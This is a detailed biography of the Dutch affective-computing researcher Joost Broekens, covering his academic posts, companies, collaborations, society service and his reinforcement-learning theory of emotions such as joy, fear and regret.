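# Joost Broekens: career and research in affective computing

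## Education, university posts and present position

Joost Broekens is a Dutch computer scientist who studies how a program might have something that works like an emotion, how robots and on-screen characters can show emotion, and how people react to these displays. He is an associate professor at the Leiden Institute of Advanced Computer Science (LIACS), Leiden University's computer science department, and heads its group for affective computing and human-robot interaction. He has co-founded two companies, one for classroom robots and one for synthetic voices, and is a past president of his field's international society.

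Affective computing is the study and design of computer systems that recognise, simulate, express or respond to emotion. For example, software that estimates a person's mood from their face recognises emotion. A game character that grows afraid when the player threatens its goals simulates emotion, and a robot that slumps while telling a sad story expresses it. Broekens has worked on all of these. In *Joost Broekens*, a web page he last edited in October 2021, he gives a practical reason for the work: people are emotional beings, so a robot that works among them has to recognise their emotions and show emotions they can identify with.

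His research repeatedly draws on two ideas from outside the field. One is appraisal, the evaluation of an event's relevance to one's own goals and well-being. In many psychological theories, emotions arise from appraisals of events rather than from the events themselves. For example, a train that arrives twenty minutes late frightens a student on the way to an exam but hardly bothers a tourist with a free afternoon. Appraisal theories are attempts to specify which evaluations go with which emotions, so they appeal to programmers, who can try to turn the evaluations into rules.

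The other is reinforcement learning, a method by which an agent (a program or robot that acts in some environment) learns by trial and error, from rewards and penalties, which actions to take. The agent gradually learns how much reward to expect from each situation and corrects that expectation when things turn out better or worse. Broekens's central proposal is that emotions are manifestations of this process. When an event leaves the agent better off than it expected, the correction is already a crude appraisal of the event as good for the agent. Leiden University's *Affective Computing and the interaction between humans and socially interactive agents*, which announced an alumni lecture he was to give in February 2026, described his current research as human-robot interaction and reinforcement learning "as a formal model for emotional appraisal".

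### Education and first posts

According to his doctoral thesis, *Affect and Learning* (Broekens, 2007), Broekens received an MSc in computer science from Delft in 2001 and then worked until the end of 2002 as a software developer for a company that built web applications. He also did occasional freelance programming for the chemicals company Akzo Nobel. In January 2003 he began a PhD at Leiden on computer models of emotion in relation to learning.

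Both of his later research themes date from those years. His first papers, from 2003 and 2004, deal with emotion in games and with formal models of appraisal for virtual characters. From 2005 he also published on simulated agents whose pleasure or displeasure influences how they behave and learn, which became the subject of his thesis. The thesis is dated 18 December 2007, and the Dutch version of his Leiden University staff profile lists J.N. Kok, Fons Verbeek and Walter Kosters as his supervisors. According to Broekens, a booklet from Leiden's science faculty listed him that year as the university's most promising scientist in computer science.

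Before finishing his thesis, Broekens left for Enschede to work as an artificial intelligence researcher at the Telematica Instituut, an information technology research institute. That job probably explains a few of his papers from 2008 and 2009 on interactive television, which had little to do with his thesis.

### TU Delft and the return to Leiden

He was not in Enschede for long. The exact date of his move to TU Delft is uncertain. It was most likely in 2008 or soon after, because in 2008 he began to publish with the Delft computer scientist Catholijn Jonker on software that helps people negotiate, a topic he worked on for years. However, a joint paper doesn't prove that he had a job there. By 2012 he was in Delft's Interactive Intelligence group, which published his technical report on facial expressions for virtual characters that year. His rank there is also unclear, because the group's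 profile of him, TU Delft's *Joost Broekens*, lists his degrees and publications but no job title or dates.

At Delft, Broekens received outside funding for two robot projects. He lists €10,000 in private sponsorship in 2012 for EVA, a home-care robot for which he also turned to crowdfunding. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* later counted EVA among the most successful crowdfunded science projects. In 2015, the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme funded Personal Assistant for healthy Lifestyle, a project in which researchers built a robot partner to help children manage their diabetes. Broekens was one of the principal investigators, and his €680,000 share of the €4.5 million total paid for two and a half doctoral positions.

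Broekens returned to Leiden between 2018 and October 2021. His 2018 paper on the theory of emotion gives Delft as his affiliation, and by October 2021 his own web page listed him as associate professor at Leiden. A return in 2018, 2019 or 2020 fits the evidence better than one in 2021. He lists Symbolic AI as a 2020 course and has taught it at Leiden every year since. LIACS's *Broekens, dr.ir. D.J*, a list of his courses and the student theses he has supervised, also shows an increase in Leiden theses from one in 2017–2018 to four in each of the next two academic years. The thesis count is weaker evidence, because he had supervised roughly one Leiden thesis a year through much of his time at Delft.

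He seems to have returned to Leiden as an assistant professor, a lower rank than he has now. An undated speaker profile, *Joost Broekens*, lists him with that title at Leiden but also includes a statement in his own words that he does his research at TU Delft, so the text was probably only partly updated around the time of the move. If the title is right, he was promoted to associate professor by October 2021.

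He also kept his ties with Delft. His 2021 page lists eight past and current doctoral candidates, six at Delft and two at Leiden, all of whom he co-supervised.

### Present position

Broekens was still an associate professor in September 2026. For a meeting in The Hague on 16 September about emotion recognition under EU law, Open Universiteit's *Emotion Recognition Systems under the AI Act* listed him as associate professor of affective computing and human-robot interaction at Leiden. Leiden's Dutch profile of him gave the equivalent rank of *universitair hoofddocent*, one step below full professor, in May 2026.

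In March 2026, Leiden University's English profile, *Joost Broekens*, listed him at the same rank, as head of the Affective Computing and Human Robot Interaction group and as a member of SAILS, a Leiden research programme that joins artificial intelligence with the social and life sciences. The biographical text needs some care because it still lists him as president elect of the international society, although he had already taken up the office by October 2021. The profile is more trustworthy on his rank and group, since the notice for the February 2026 lecture gives the same details.

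Broekens calls the group's lab the "(a)social creatures lab", and it studies social interaction with and between artificial creatures. His 2026 publications are closely related to this subject. *Social robots* (de Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026), with Broekens as the Leiden co-author, pooled earlier studies of how much people learn from social robots. *The Correlation Between Emotion in Text and Speech Segments is Limited* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) compared the emotion in written words with the emotion in the voice speaking them.

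### Teaching

Broekens developed a master's course on affective computing while he was a doctoral student. According to his own list, he taught it in 2006 and every year from 2010 to 2016, and Social Signal Processing, a course he developed with others, then replaced it until 2019. He also taught Computational Intelligence from 2012 to 2018. He was Delft's computer science teacher of the year for 2017–2018.

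On his 2021 page, Broekens described himself as co-developer and study adviser of Leiden University's bachelor's programme in artificial intelligence. The programme opened in September 2022 as Data Science and Artificial Intelligence. Leiden University (2022) announced the start in a notice about its new director of education, Frank Takes, who ran the programme at first. In November 2025, the university announced in *Two new programme directors to start in the new year* (2025) that Broekens would succeed Takes as programme director in early 2026. The number of bachelor's students at LIACS had more than doubled in four years, and the institute wanted separate directors for computer science and the newer degree. Takes said that Broekens had been involved from the beginning, as a lecturer and as curriculum and programme manager.

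The directorship was announced in advance, and the staff profiles of spring 2026 do not mention it. Their text is old, so the omission means little. He probably took up the post as planned.

In the announcement, he said he wants the degree's students to build on the foundations of computer science, with depth and autonomy. He also wants lecturers to have the time and trust to put teaching first: "we choose a human approach over unnecessary bureaucracy." He argued that as AI becomes more important, the programme should concentrate on what makes people unique, including understanding, judgement, collaboration and the ability to think with and about technology.

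For 2026–2027 LIACS has him down for four bachelor's courses:

| Course | Credits | Taught with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolic AI | 6 | alone |
| Embodied Conversational Agents | 6 | Z. Ren |
| Digital Skills and Programming Introduction | 3 | C. Athanasiadis |
| Artificial Intelligence & Robotics Challenge | 2 | T. Moerland |

Symbolic AI concerns programs that reason with explicit rules and symbols. Embodied conversational agents are talking characters with a body, either on a screen or as a robot. The course on these agents is new to his timetable, which included Human-Robot Interaction until 2023–2024 and Human-Agent Interaction for the next two years. His co-teacher Thomas Moerland is one of his former doctoral candidates from Delft.

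The student theses have moved in a similar direction. LIACS lists more than fifty that he supervised or co-supervised, the oldest from 2005–2006. Many recent ones still involve robots, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have appeared regularly since 2022–2023. Students have studied whether these models can reason about other people's thoughts, how to prompt a smaller model to give emotional support, and how a model might help with misunderstandings in mathematics.

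### Interactive Robotics and Daisys

Interactive Robotics makes software for social robots. The investor database Zonebourse, in *Joost Broekens*, dates the company to August 2016 and lists its three founders as Broekens, Joachim de Greeff and Koen Hindriks, a Delft researcher who later appears as its chief executive. The date agrees reasonably well with *Interactive Robotics gives digital education in Germany a boost* (2023), in which the regional development agency InnovationQuarter describes the firm as a TU Delft spin-off that was almost six years old when it applied for help entering the German market.

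The product is a cloud platform that lets people without technical training work with robots, mainly in schools and healthcare. Classrooms often use NAO, a small humanoid robot. According to TU Delft, NAO can give quizzes about healthy eating, discuss children's books and practise words with pupils, who can also learn to program it. To help pupils learn this, the company commissioned a ten-week student project, *Robot Block-Based Programming*. The students built a web page where children assemble a program from ready-made blocks and send it to the robot, and tested it in a classroom during development.

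The company was still in business in December 2023, with Dinesh Persad as chief executive. It had hoped to reach German schools through educational publishers, as it had done in the Netherlands, but the German publishers were not ready for lessons in robotics and programming. It turned instead to firms that provide guest lessons and online training, and then did the same in the Netherlands. Broekens was initially its chief technology officer (CTO). He had probably given up the role by October 2021, when the heading of his own page called him "co-founder and former CTO". A paragraph further down that page still lists him as CTO, as do his Leiden profiles, which use the same outdated biography.

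Broekens's other company, Daisys, is based in Leiden and turns written text into speech. He spoke as its CTO in HiddenWires' *AI startup creates realistic voice technology breakthrough*, a trade report on the launch of its technology. He said that the team had made several important adjustments to existing basic technology and had needed to train its models on the right balance of speech data. In Speech Technology's *Daisys Creates Customizable TTS Voices*, the company argued that natural-sounding synthetic voices had until then always been copies of professional speakers, and that not everyone wants to lend out their voice without control over what it is made to say. Daisys's selling point is that it generates new voices that belong to nobody, whose gender, speed and pitch users can change in real time. The company says it is the first in the world to do this.

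There is less evidence about the current state of Daisys. In May 2026 the *DAISYS* page in the software directory G2 still listed the company's SPEAK tool, with a free plan and controls for emotion and emphasis, but such listings can remain after a product is discontinued. Broekens's role may have changed too. His Dutch staff profile of May 2026 lists two outside activities, "scientific adviser" and "co-founder", without naming a company for either, and does not mention the CTO role.

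## Collaborators and service to the affective computing community

Broekens has worked with five colleagues for about a decade or longer: Catholijn Jonker, Mark Neerincx, Aske Plaat, Thomas Moerland and Koen Hindriks, a co-founder of Interactive Robotics. Much of their joint work, including software for negotiators and a series of papers on how programs plan and learn, has little to do with emotion.

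### Catholijn Jonker and negotiation support

Jonker works in Delft's Interactive Intelligence group and also has a Leiden affiliation. Broekens lists about twenty-five publications with her from 2008 to 2018. Ten are about negotiation, and several others are about emotion in learning agents.

Their first joint paper, from 2008, was about preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone wants in enough detail for a program to use it. This is hard because a job applicant, for example, may know that she wants a higher salary and more free time, but not how much salary she would give up for an extra day off, which a program needs in order to suggest bids. In 2009 they published design guidelines for negotiation software, based on experts' views, and in 2010 they wrote with John-Jules Meyer about software that takes the negotiators' emotions into account.

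The best-known product of this work is probably the Pocket Negotiator, a general-purpose program that supports people in negotiations. Jonker, Broekens, Hindriks and others introduced it in a 2017 paper.

They also built a training system in which people practise negotiating in virtual reality. In 2011, Broekens, Jonker and four co-authors published a short paper on its validity, and in 2012 they reported that the training increased both knowledge of negotiation and skill at it. The gain in knowledge seems the more reliable finding, because other researchers later counted the 2012 system among those that teach people about negotiation without clearly improving how they perform or behave.

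*Simulated thoughts in virtual reality for negotiation training enhance self-efficacy and knowledge* describes a later Delft system meant to improve people's confidence as well as their knowledge. Users negotiate with virtual characters while a personalised voice-over gives them simulated thoughts about what is happening. Broekens himself moved on to studying negotiations between people and virtual characters. With other co-authors, he published studies of the effects of a character's warmth in 2019 and of its voice in 2020.

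### Neerincx, Hindriks and the diabetes robot

Broekens began publishing with both Neerincx and Hindriks in 2010, when all three were interested in robots that care for people. Neerincx, who studies how people work with robots and other intelligent systems, co-wrote papers with five of the six Delft doctoral candidates whom Broekens co-supervised, and Hindriks co-wrote papers with three of them. Many of these papers are about how a robot should move, speak or explain itself.

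Their largest joint project was Personal Assistant for healthy Lifestyle (PAL), the European diabetes project. A robot that helps children manage type 1 diabetes needs to track what a child is trying to learn and how the child feels about it. In 2016 Neerincx, Broekens and colleagues therefore published a set of ontologies for the project. An ontology is a formal list of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them, which lets different parts of a system share information. For example, the part that sets goals and the part that selects the robot's words both need to represent counting carbohydrates as a step towards eating independently.

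In 2019 the team published an overview of how they had designed the robot partner. The same year Frank Kaptein, one of the doctoral candidates, worked with Broekens, Hindriks and Neerincx on a published evaluation of the explanations such a system gives children over a longer period. The work on goals continued longest. In 2024, nine years after the grant, Broekens, Neerincx and others published a journal article on a goal ontology for personalised learning, which they had implemented in software that helps children manage their own health.

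### Aske Plaat and virtual reflexes

Plaat was at Tilburg University when he and Broekens published their first joint paper, *Virtual Reflexes* (Jonker, Broekens and Plaat, 2014), about virtual characters that help people practise social skills. By 2018 he had moved to Leiden, where he now teaches reinforcement learning. He also co-authored Broekens's 2023 paper on emotion and language models.

At the time, the software behind a virtual character usually detected what a trainee did, interpreted it, decided on a response and then moved the character's body. Jonker and colleagues argued that interpreting and deciding cause delays and unrealistic behaviour, since people often react physically before they think. They proposed connecting the character's senses directly to its muscles through many small "reflex nodes" that run at the same time. Emotion and reasoning can adjust the reflexes, but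 the character moves without waiting for them.

Their example is a training program for dealing with aggression. An angry man, played by the computer, walks into a welfare office to demand his money from Barney, a nervous new employee. One reflex node controls how far the man leans:

lean = C × (preferred distance − actual distance)

Negative numbers mean leaning forward. C goes from 0 to 1 as the man becomes more aroused, and his preferred distance shrinks as he feels more dominant. At the start he is as aroused and dominant as the model allows, so C is 1 and his preferred distance is 0.2 metres. When Barney is 4 metres away, the lean is −3.8, and the man has to walk forward to keep his balance. At 2 metres the lean is −1.8, so he slows down but keeps walking. If Barney backs away to 2.5 metres, the forward lean increases to −2.3 and the man speeds up again.

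When someone retreats, the man chases them because of the distance between them, although the program has no specific rule for chasing. If Barney stays calm, the man's arousal and dominance fall, he prefers to stand further away, and the two settle at a stable distance. The authors worked through this scenario on paper, so it remained unknown whether the training would help real employees.

### Thomas Moerland and joint work on planning and learning

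Moerland studied mathematics and medicine at Leiden before starting a doctorate at Delft. His first paper with Broekens and Jonker, in 2016, was about fear and hope in learning agents, but most of their later work did not involve emotion. He received the doctorate on 10 March 2021 for *The Intersection of Planning and Learning* (Moerland, 2021). Jonker and Plaat were his promotors, the professors who formally supervise a Dutch doctorate, and Broekens was the copromotor, or co-supervisor.

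Moerland is now an assistant professor at Leiden. He and Broekens have taught the Artificial Intelligence & Robotics Challenge together every year since 2023–2024. In 2026–2027 Moerland also teaches an introduction to reinforcement learning and a master's seminar on more advanced methods, according to LIACS's *Moerland, dr. T*.

The thesis is about reinforcement learning and planning, two ways for a program to choose a series of actions. In planning, the program works out what its actions would lead to before taking them. Moerland, Broekens, Plaat and Jonker wrote three papers on how the two methods are related and how to combine them.

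#### A0C

The first was *A0C* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018), presented at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero searches possible continuations from the current position, using a neural network to prioritise moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are. It then trains the network on the moves that the search visited most often. This improves the next search, and the cycle repeats.

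This works well when there is a limited list of moves. A robot's motor, however, can apply any force within a range, so the program can't try every option. Moerland and colleagues made three main changes:

- The search considers only a few actions at first and adds more as it returns to the same situation. With their settings, the number of actions is about the square root of the number of visits, so it considers about ten actions after a hundred visits.
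- The network proposes the new actions, which steers the search away from those that have already done badly.
- The network learns to favour actions in proportion to how often the search visited them, even though it has no complete list to compare them with. The authors also had to reward it for keeping some variety, because it otherwise tended to settle on nearly identical actions and stop exploring.

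They tested the method on a standard exercise, swinging a pendulum upright, and the program learned to do it. It seemed to learn best with about ten simulated runs before each action. With more runs, it finished fewer attempts in the same time and trained its network less often. With only one, it had little search information from which to improve the network. They concluded that a program needs both search and learning, with a "sweet spot" between them. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited because they tested only one simple task, and performance dipped unexpectedly at 25 runs, which they thought might be an accident of their training schedule.

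#### The unifying framework

*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) appeared in a journal in 2022. Planning and reinforcement learning have largely separate research communities, and the authors wanted to show that the two fields' methods are variations on the same procedure.

They first had to define the difference between planning and learning. One possible difference is that a planner has a model, meaning that it can find out what would happen after any action in any situation. Someone with a map can follow a route in their head, return to the junction and consider another, while someone without a map has to walk the route and can only continue from wherever they end up. Another possible difference is that a planner works out a temporary solution for the situations it is considering, while a learner permanently stores a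 solution for all situations.

The two answers conflict for programs like AlphaZero, which has a model and also stores what it learns. Moerland and colleagues let the stored solution decide. AlphaZero therefore counts as model-based reinforcement learning:

| Method | Has a model | Stores a solution for all situations | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | yes | no | Monte Carlo tree search |
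| Model-free reinforcement learning | no | yes | Q-learning |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | yes | yes | AlphaZero |

In their framework, every method repeatedly picks a situation, tries out one or more series of actions from it, and uses the results to improve its estimate of how much reward to expect. The differences lie in seven groups of choices:

1. what kind of solution to store
2. which situation to work on next
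3. how many attempts to make, and how far ahead to go
4. which actions to try
5. how to estimate the reward beyond the point where an attempt stops
6. how to carry the results back to the starting situation
7. how to update the solution

For example, a model-free learner can make only one attempt from each situation, because it can't go back and try again, whereas a planner can make thousands.

The authors warned experienced readers that many of the individual ideas would be familiar. Their contribution was a common structure for methods that textbooks treat in separate chapters. They limited it to methods that exploit the step-by-step structure of a problem, which excludes evolutionary algorithms, for example.

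#### The survey of model-based reinforcement learning

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020), which became a 118-page journal article in 2023, is about programs that combine a model with a stored solution. Sometimes the programmer can supply the model, as with the rules of chess, but otherwise the program has to learn it. The simplest way is to count. If the program has pushed a door ten times and the door opened eight times, it estimates an 80% chance that pushing will open it. Counting becomes impractical when there are many possible situations, so programs often use neural networks to generalise from similar cases.

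The main advantage of a model is that the program can practise on it, and so needs less real-world experience. It can also reuse the model when its goal changes. But using a model takes more computation and adds settings to tune, and errors in a learned model can mislead the program. The authors saw an important limitation in programs with learned models, which tended to learn from less data than model-free ones but end up performing worse. They also returned to the pendulum experiment's question of how much to plan and how much to learn. They thought a program should probably adjust the balance as it gathers data, rather than have its designers fix it in advance.

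The survey has one link to Broekens's work on emotion. A program with a model can show people its plans as well as its goals, and the survey cites research in which learning agents use emotions to make themselves easier to understand.

### The international society

The Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing (AAAC) grew out of a research network funded by the European Union. It started in June 2007 as the HUMAINE Association, according to USC ICT's *ICT Researcher Named to Leadership Post* (2007). Its main activity is the conference on Affective Computing and Intelligent Interaction (ACII). According to AAAC's *Committees*, volunteers assess bids to host conferences and check the quality of the conferences' peer review. They also arrange lectures and summer schools, choose fellows, and award prizes for theses and papers. The society also runs an online seminar about once a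 month, partly to introduce newcomers to the field.

Broekens joined the executive committee of the Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing (AAAC) in 2015 and was its president from 2021 to 2023. The AAAC called him president emeritus in its January 2024 notice for his seminar *What Reinforcement Learning can tell us about Emotions* (Broekens, 2024). It now lists Gary McKeown as president, so the title "president elect" on Broekens's Leiden profiles is out of date.

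There is little public evidence of what he personally did as president. The clearest change in those years is that ACII became an annual conference. The seventh was in 2017 and the eighth in 2019, but the eleventh was in 2023 and the twelfth in 2024. The switch most likely came during his presidency, although it isn't clear whose idea it was.

The 2023 conference was held at the MIT Media Lab, in the last year of his term. Some of the papers were about the field's own risks. *Ethical Risks, Concerns, and Practices of Affective Computing* (2023) analysed the ethical impact statements in 70 papers accepted for ACII to find which dangers researchers saw in their own work and what they did about them. Two Leiden researchers argued that widely used datasets do not represent society well. Leiden University's *Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (2023) reports their warning that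 systems trained on these datasets may work less well for some people because of their race, age or mental health.

### Editorial work, conferences and workshops

By October 2021, Broekens was an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, a leading journal in the field. In 2013, he edited a special issue of the journal with Tibor Bosse and Stacy Marsella on the difficulties of modelling emotion in computers. He has also served on the editorial board of *Adaptive Behavior*.

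Most of his conference work has been for ACII and for Intelligent Virtual Agents, a conference about on-screen characters and similar systems:

| Conference | Role | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACII | Web and publicity chair | 2013 |
| ACII | Steering committee and senior programme committee | 2015, 2017, 2019 |
| ACII | Workshops chair | 2017, 2019 |
| Intelligent Virtual Agents | Co-organiser and programme chair | 2015 |
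| Intelligent Virtual Agents | Senior programme committee | 2016–2020 |

He was also the main organiser of two workshops at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, which hosts small scientific meetings, and obtained €7,000 for each. The first, in 2011, was about standards in emotion modelling. Researchers had built many computer models of emotion from different psychological theories, which made them hard to compare. Hindriks and Broekens contributed a comparison of formal theories of emotion, and Broekens later co-edited a 2014 book on emotion modelling that includes work from the meeting. The second, "Emotions as Feedback Signals", took place in 2016, two years before he published his own theory of emotion.

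## Theory and simulations of emotion in learning agents

Broekens first studied how emotion affects learning, and about ten years later he proposed that emotion comes from learning. During that time, he and his co-authors gave up one account of hope and fear.

### Artificial affect

In his thesis, Broekens gave simulated agents "artificial affect", a measure of how positive or negative a situation is for the agent. It covers only this dimension, called valence, so it can't distinguish fear from sadness, for example.

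In some experiments, affect controlled how much the agent explored. Any learning agent has to choose between repeating the action that has worked best so far and trying another that might work better. If it never explores, it may miss a shortcut through a maze, but if it always does, it gains nothing from what it has learned. In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens later described how a mood-like signal can manage this trade-off by changing how randomly the agent chooses actions. In a 2007 article with his supervisors Kosters and Verbeek, affect instead helped select which possible futures the agent simulated before acting.

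The thesis also deals with a person's affect, using software that analysed someone's facial expressions and passed the result to a simulated robot as feedback. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) reported in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* that such feedback made an agent learn faster than one without it.

Broekens concluded only that affect can help learning in some cases. This left open what makes a particular learning signal joy or fear, which became the main question of his later work.

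### Joy and distress as the TD error

His answer uses two quantities from reinforcement learning. The state value, V(s), is the total future reward, discounted by delay, that an agent expects from a situation s. The temporal difference (TD) error, δ, is how much better or worse a situation has just turned out than the agent expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ is the one it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. So r + γV(s′) is the agent's new estimate of the value of s, and V(s) is its old one. In *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, Broekens and Baarslag (2014) give the simplest way to learn from the difference δ, which is to add a fraction α of it, called the learning rate, to V(s).

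For example, suppose that every trial ends with a reward of 10. Nothing follows, so V(s′) is 0. The learning rate is 0.5 and V(s) starts at 0. On the fourth trial, the reward fails to arrive:

| Trial | Reward | V(s) before | δ | V(s) after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.75 | −8.75 | 4.375 |

If a positive temporal difference error (δ) is joy and a negative one is distress, the agent's joy fades over three trials although the reward stays the same. When the reward doesn't come, the distress is almost as strong as the initial joy. Broekens and Baarslag used this fading to argue that joy can't be the reward itself, because people get used to good things but a reward signal doesn't weaken with repetition.

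*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) makes the same point with an example about money. Two people who have the same amount feel very different if one has just won half a million and the other has just lost half a million.

### Hope and fear as state value

The first detailed model grew out of a Delft master's thesis that Broekens supervised, Jacobs (2013), *Mapping Elements of Reinforcement Learning to Human Emotions*. In the version that Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014) published as *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, joy also depends on how unexpected the outcome was:

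joy = (r + V(s′) − V(s)) × (1 − P)

P is the probability that the agent's action would lead to s′. An improvement of 10 that was 90% likely produces a joy of 1, while one that was 10% likely produces a joy of 9. A negative result represents distress. V(s) alone represents hope when it is positive and fear when it is negative.

Jacobs and colleagues let an agent collect rewards in a maze and checked whether these signals behaved like emotions. Joy faded with repetition, and fear decreased as the agent learned that a situation could also have other outcomes. Joy and distress became stronger when the task was more random. They also appeared before hope and fear, as they do in infants, but this is weak evidence because V(s) changes only after a TD error, so the order is built into the model. Jacobs and colleagues could not confirm their prediction that lower expectations reduce hope and make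 later joy or distress more intense. A journal version, *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear*, followed in 2015.

Broekens and Baarslag applied the model to gambling by comparing three kinds of agent on four small grid tasks. A realistic agent weighed outcomes by their true probabilities, an optimistic one assumed that it controlled its own actions, and an overly optimistic one assumed that it also controlled the results. Only the overly optimistic agent became a persistent gambler. Greater optimism was also associated with more intense joy and less fear, although low fear is expected in an agent that gives bad outcomes too little weight.

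By then the authors had noticed that V(s), as a single number, can't be both positive and negative, even though a person can feel hope and fear about the same situation. They therefore split V(s) into a part from good prospects and a part from bad ones.

### Hope and fear as anticipation

In 2016, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker replaced V(s) altogether in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They objected that V(s) averages over all possible futures. If an agent has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, V(s) is 0, which would mean neither hope nor fear.

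In the new model, the agent simulates possible futures, calculates the TD error for each, and multiplies it by the probability of reaching that future. Hope is the highest positive result and fear is the most negative one, so the agent in the example has a hope of 5 and a fear of −5. The multiplication follows the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein's view that the strength of an emotion depends on how likely a state of affairs seems and how desirable it is. The agent needs model-based reinforcement learning to look ahead, but looking ahead also lets it report which event it fears.

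Broekens gave a second reason in 2018, explicitly correcting his earlier view. Learned values settle at a constant level, whereas hope and fear fade with familiarity. If the agent kept receiving the reward of 10, V(s) would settle near 10, and under the old model the agent would be just as hopeful on the thousandth trial as on the hundredth. But a hiker on a dangerous mountain path becomes less afraid after a few hours without slipping, though some fear can remain if the outcome is still uncertain.

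A simulated taxi shows the role of uncertainty. It had to deliver a passenger, and 30% of its drop-off attempts failed. It first succeeded after about 400 steps but showed no hope, because it had learned only from successful drop-offs and so treated success as certain. After a drop-off failed, around step 500, it began to show hope as it approached the destination.

To simulate fear, Moerland and colleagues used a grid with a cliff along one side. The agent gained 0.02 for reaching its goal, lost 0.001 for an ordinary step and lost 1 for falling. On the squares next to the cliff, it had a 0.01 chance of slipping in each of the four directions, so the best route was one row further from the cliff.

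The study measured the agent's fear at one to four steps from the edge of a cliff. When the agent simulated 100 four-step futures, it detected the cliff from every distance. When it simulated 15 four-step futures or 100 two-step futures, it sometimes missed the cliff from three or four steps away.

They also compared two ways of choosing actions. An agent that usually took the best action but sometimes moved at random was especially afraid beside the cliff, where one random step could be fatal. An agent that chose actions more often the better they looked hardly considered stepping off, but it did consider walking on the slippery squares, so it was more afraid at a distance.

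Broekens later interpreted less randomness in the imagined actions as a stronger feeling of control, and more simulated futures as more rumination. He reported that fear increased with rumination and closeness to the cliff, and decreased with perceived control, as it does in people.

The result for closeness is the most convincing. The extra simulations match rumination more loosely, because they helped the agent find a danger it might have missed, whereas a person who ruminates usually returns to one they already know about. The result for control also seems less general than his summary suggests, since which agent showed more fear depended on the distance.

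The agents' simulated fear also depended on the size of the penalties. In early versions the penalty for falling was too small, so agents far from the cliff were more afraid of a likely step backwards than of an unlikely fall. The final version penalized a fall 1,000 times as heavily as a step, a ratio the authors themselves called debatable.

### The TDRL theory of emotion

In the 2018 paper, Broekens extended the idea to every emotion. According to his temporal difference reinforcement learning (TDRL) theory of emotion, all emotions are manifestations of the assessment of temporal difference errors. In this account, a person steps back from an edge because they anticipate a loss and adjust how attractive each action is. Fear is how that adjustment manifests itself, not what causes the step.

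This requires a definition of emotion, and he set five criteria:

1. An emotion is a reaction to an event, which can be imaginary.
2. It is a positive or negative experience.
3. It has its basis in bodily sensations and needs but is not identical to them.
4. It gives feedback about what has happened or might happen.
5. It reflects a change in future behaviour.

The criteria exclude several familiar candidates for emotions. Surprise can be neutral, rather than good or bad. Rage and sexual drive, which Broekens calls "proto-emotions", are hard-wired responses that can occur without evaluating an event. Gustatory disgust, the reaction to a foul taste, is a fixed signal like pain. Moods last too long and aren't reactions to a particular event.

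These exclusions make the claim about "all emotions" easier to defend. Surprise and disgust are among the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions, so a critic could say that Broekens has excluded some difficult cases by definition. He concedes that whether surprise counts as an emotion is a matter of definition.

Broekens argues that emotions and TD errors both arise when a change matters to the individual, alter what the individual does next, and serve its long-term well-being. He adds that brain areas involved in emotion, such as the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, also seem to process rewards. This makes a connection plausible, but two processes can share brain areas and a purpose without being the same.

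The theory offers a further reason why children have stronger and more frequent emotions than adults. The usual explanation is that adults are better at controlling theirs. Broekens suggests that adults have also finished much of their learning, so fewer events produce a large TD error.

Broekens builds on the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who explains emotions as products of rewards and punishments, but the two differ on what makes emotions distinct. In Rolls's account, restated in 2025 in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, different basic rewards produce different emotions. Broekens sees emotion as more like a common currency, so different rewards, such as money and a holiday, can produce the same joy rather than a separate "money joy" and "holiday joy".

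### Disappointment and regret

Broekens explains disappointment as the correction of a hope that was too high, and relief as the same correction applied to fear. His example of disappointment is a lottery ticket on which every number is right except the last. Each correct number raises the value of the player's situation and brings a little joy in advance. When the last number is wrong, the player loses all of this gain, which is a negative TD error. To be disappointed rather than just distressed, the player must also realise that the loss comes from an earlier expectation.

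Regret needed a separate model, which Broekens and Dai (2019) presented in *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret*. The paper already gives Leiden as his affiliation, so he had returned there by 2019. In this model, an agent regrets an action only if new information makes another action look better:

regret = new value of the best action − new value of the chosen action

They tested this in a maze with candy worth 20 on the left and a target worth 30 on the right. Once the agent had learned to go right, they lowered the target's reward to 29, 10 or −30. At 29 there was no regret, because going right was still the best choice, though the result was slightly disappointing. At 10, going left would have been better.

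The harder problem was to make the agent regret the right action, the turn at the junction. Of the three methods tested for revising the agent's values, one produced regret only about the last step before the target, and another spread it over the whole route. Regret centred on the junction only when the agent simulated what would have happened after each alternative action.

Broekens and Dai count this as new evidence for the theory. That seems fair for the claim that a TD error can trigger regret. But the result also shows that the TD error leaves out much of what regret involves, because the agent had to compare its choice with actions it never took.

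### Limits of the theory, animals and machines

Broekens acknowledges that the theory doesn't explain emotional reactions to music or humour. It doesn't cover mood either, although he suggests that mood might be the current level of value and emotions might be changes in that level.

The theory has a bigger gap in its treatment of social emotions. Broekens describes an angry expression as a way of passing a negative temporal difference (TD) error on to the person responsible, and guilt as that person's resulting adjustment. To have either emotion, an agent must know who caused what, which standard reinforcement learning has no way to represent. Explaining "all emotions" therefore remains more a research aim than an achieved result.

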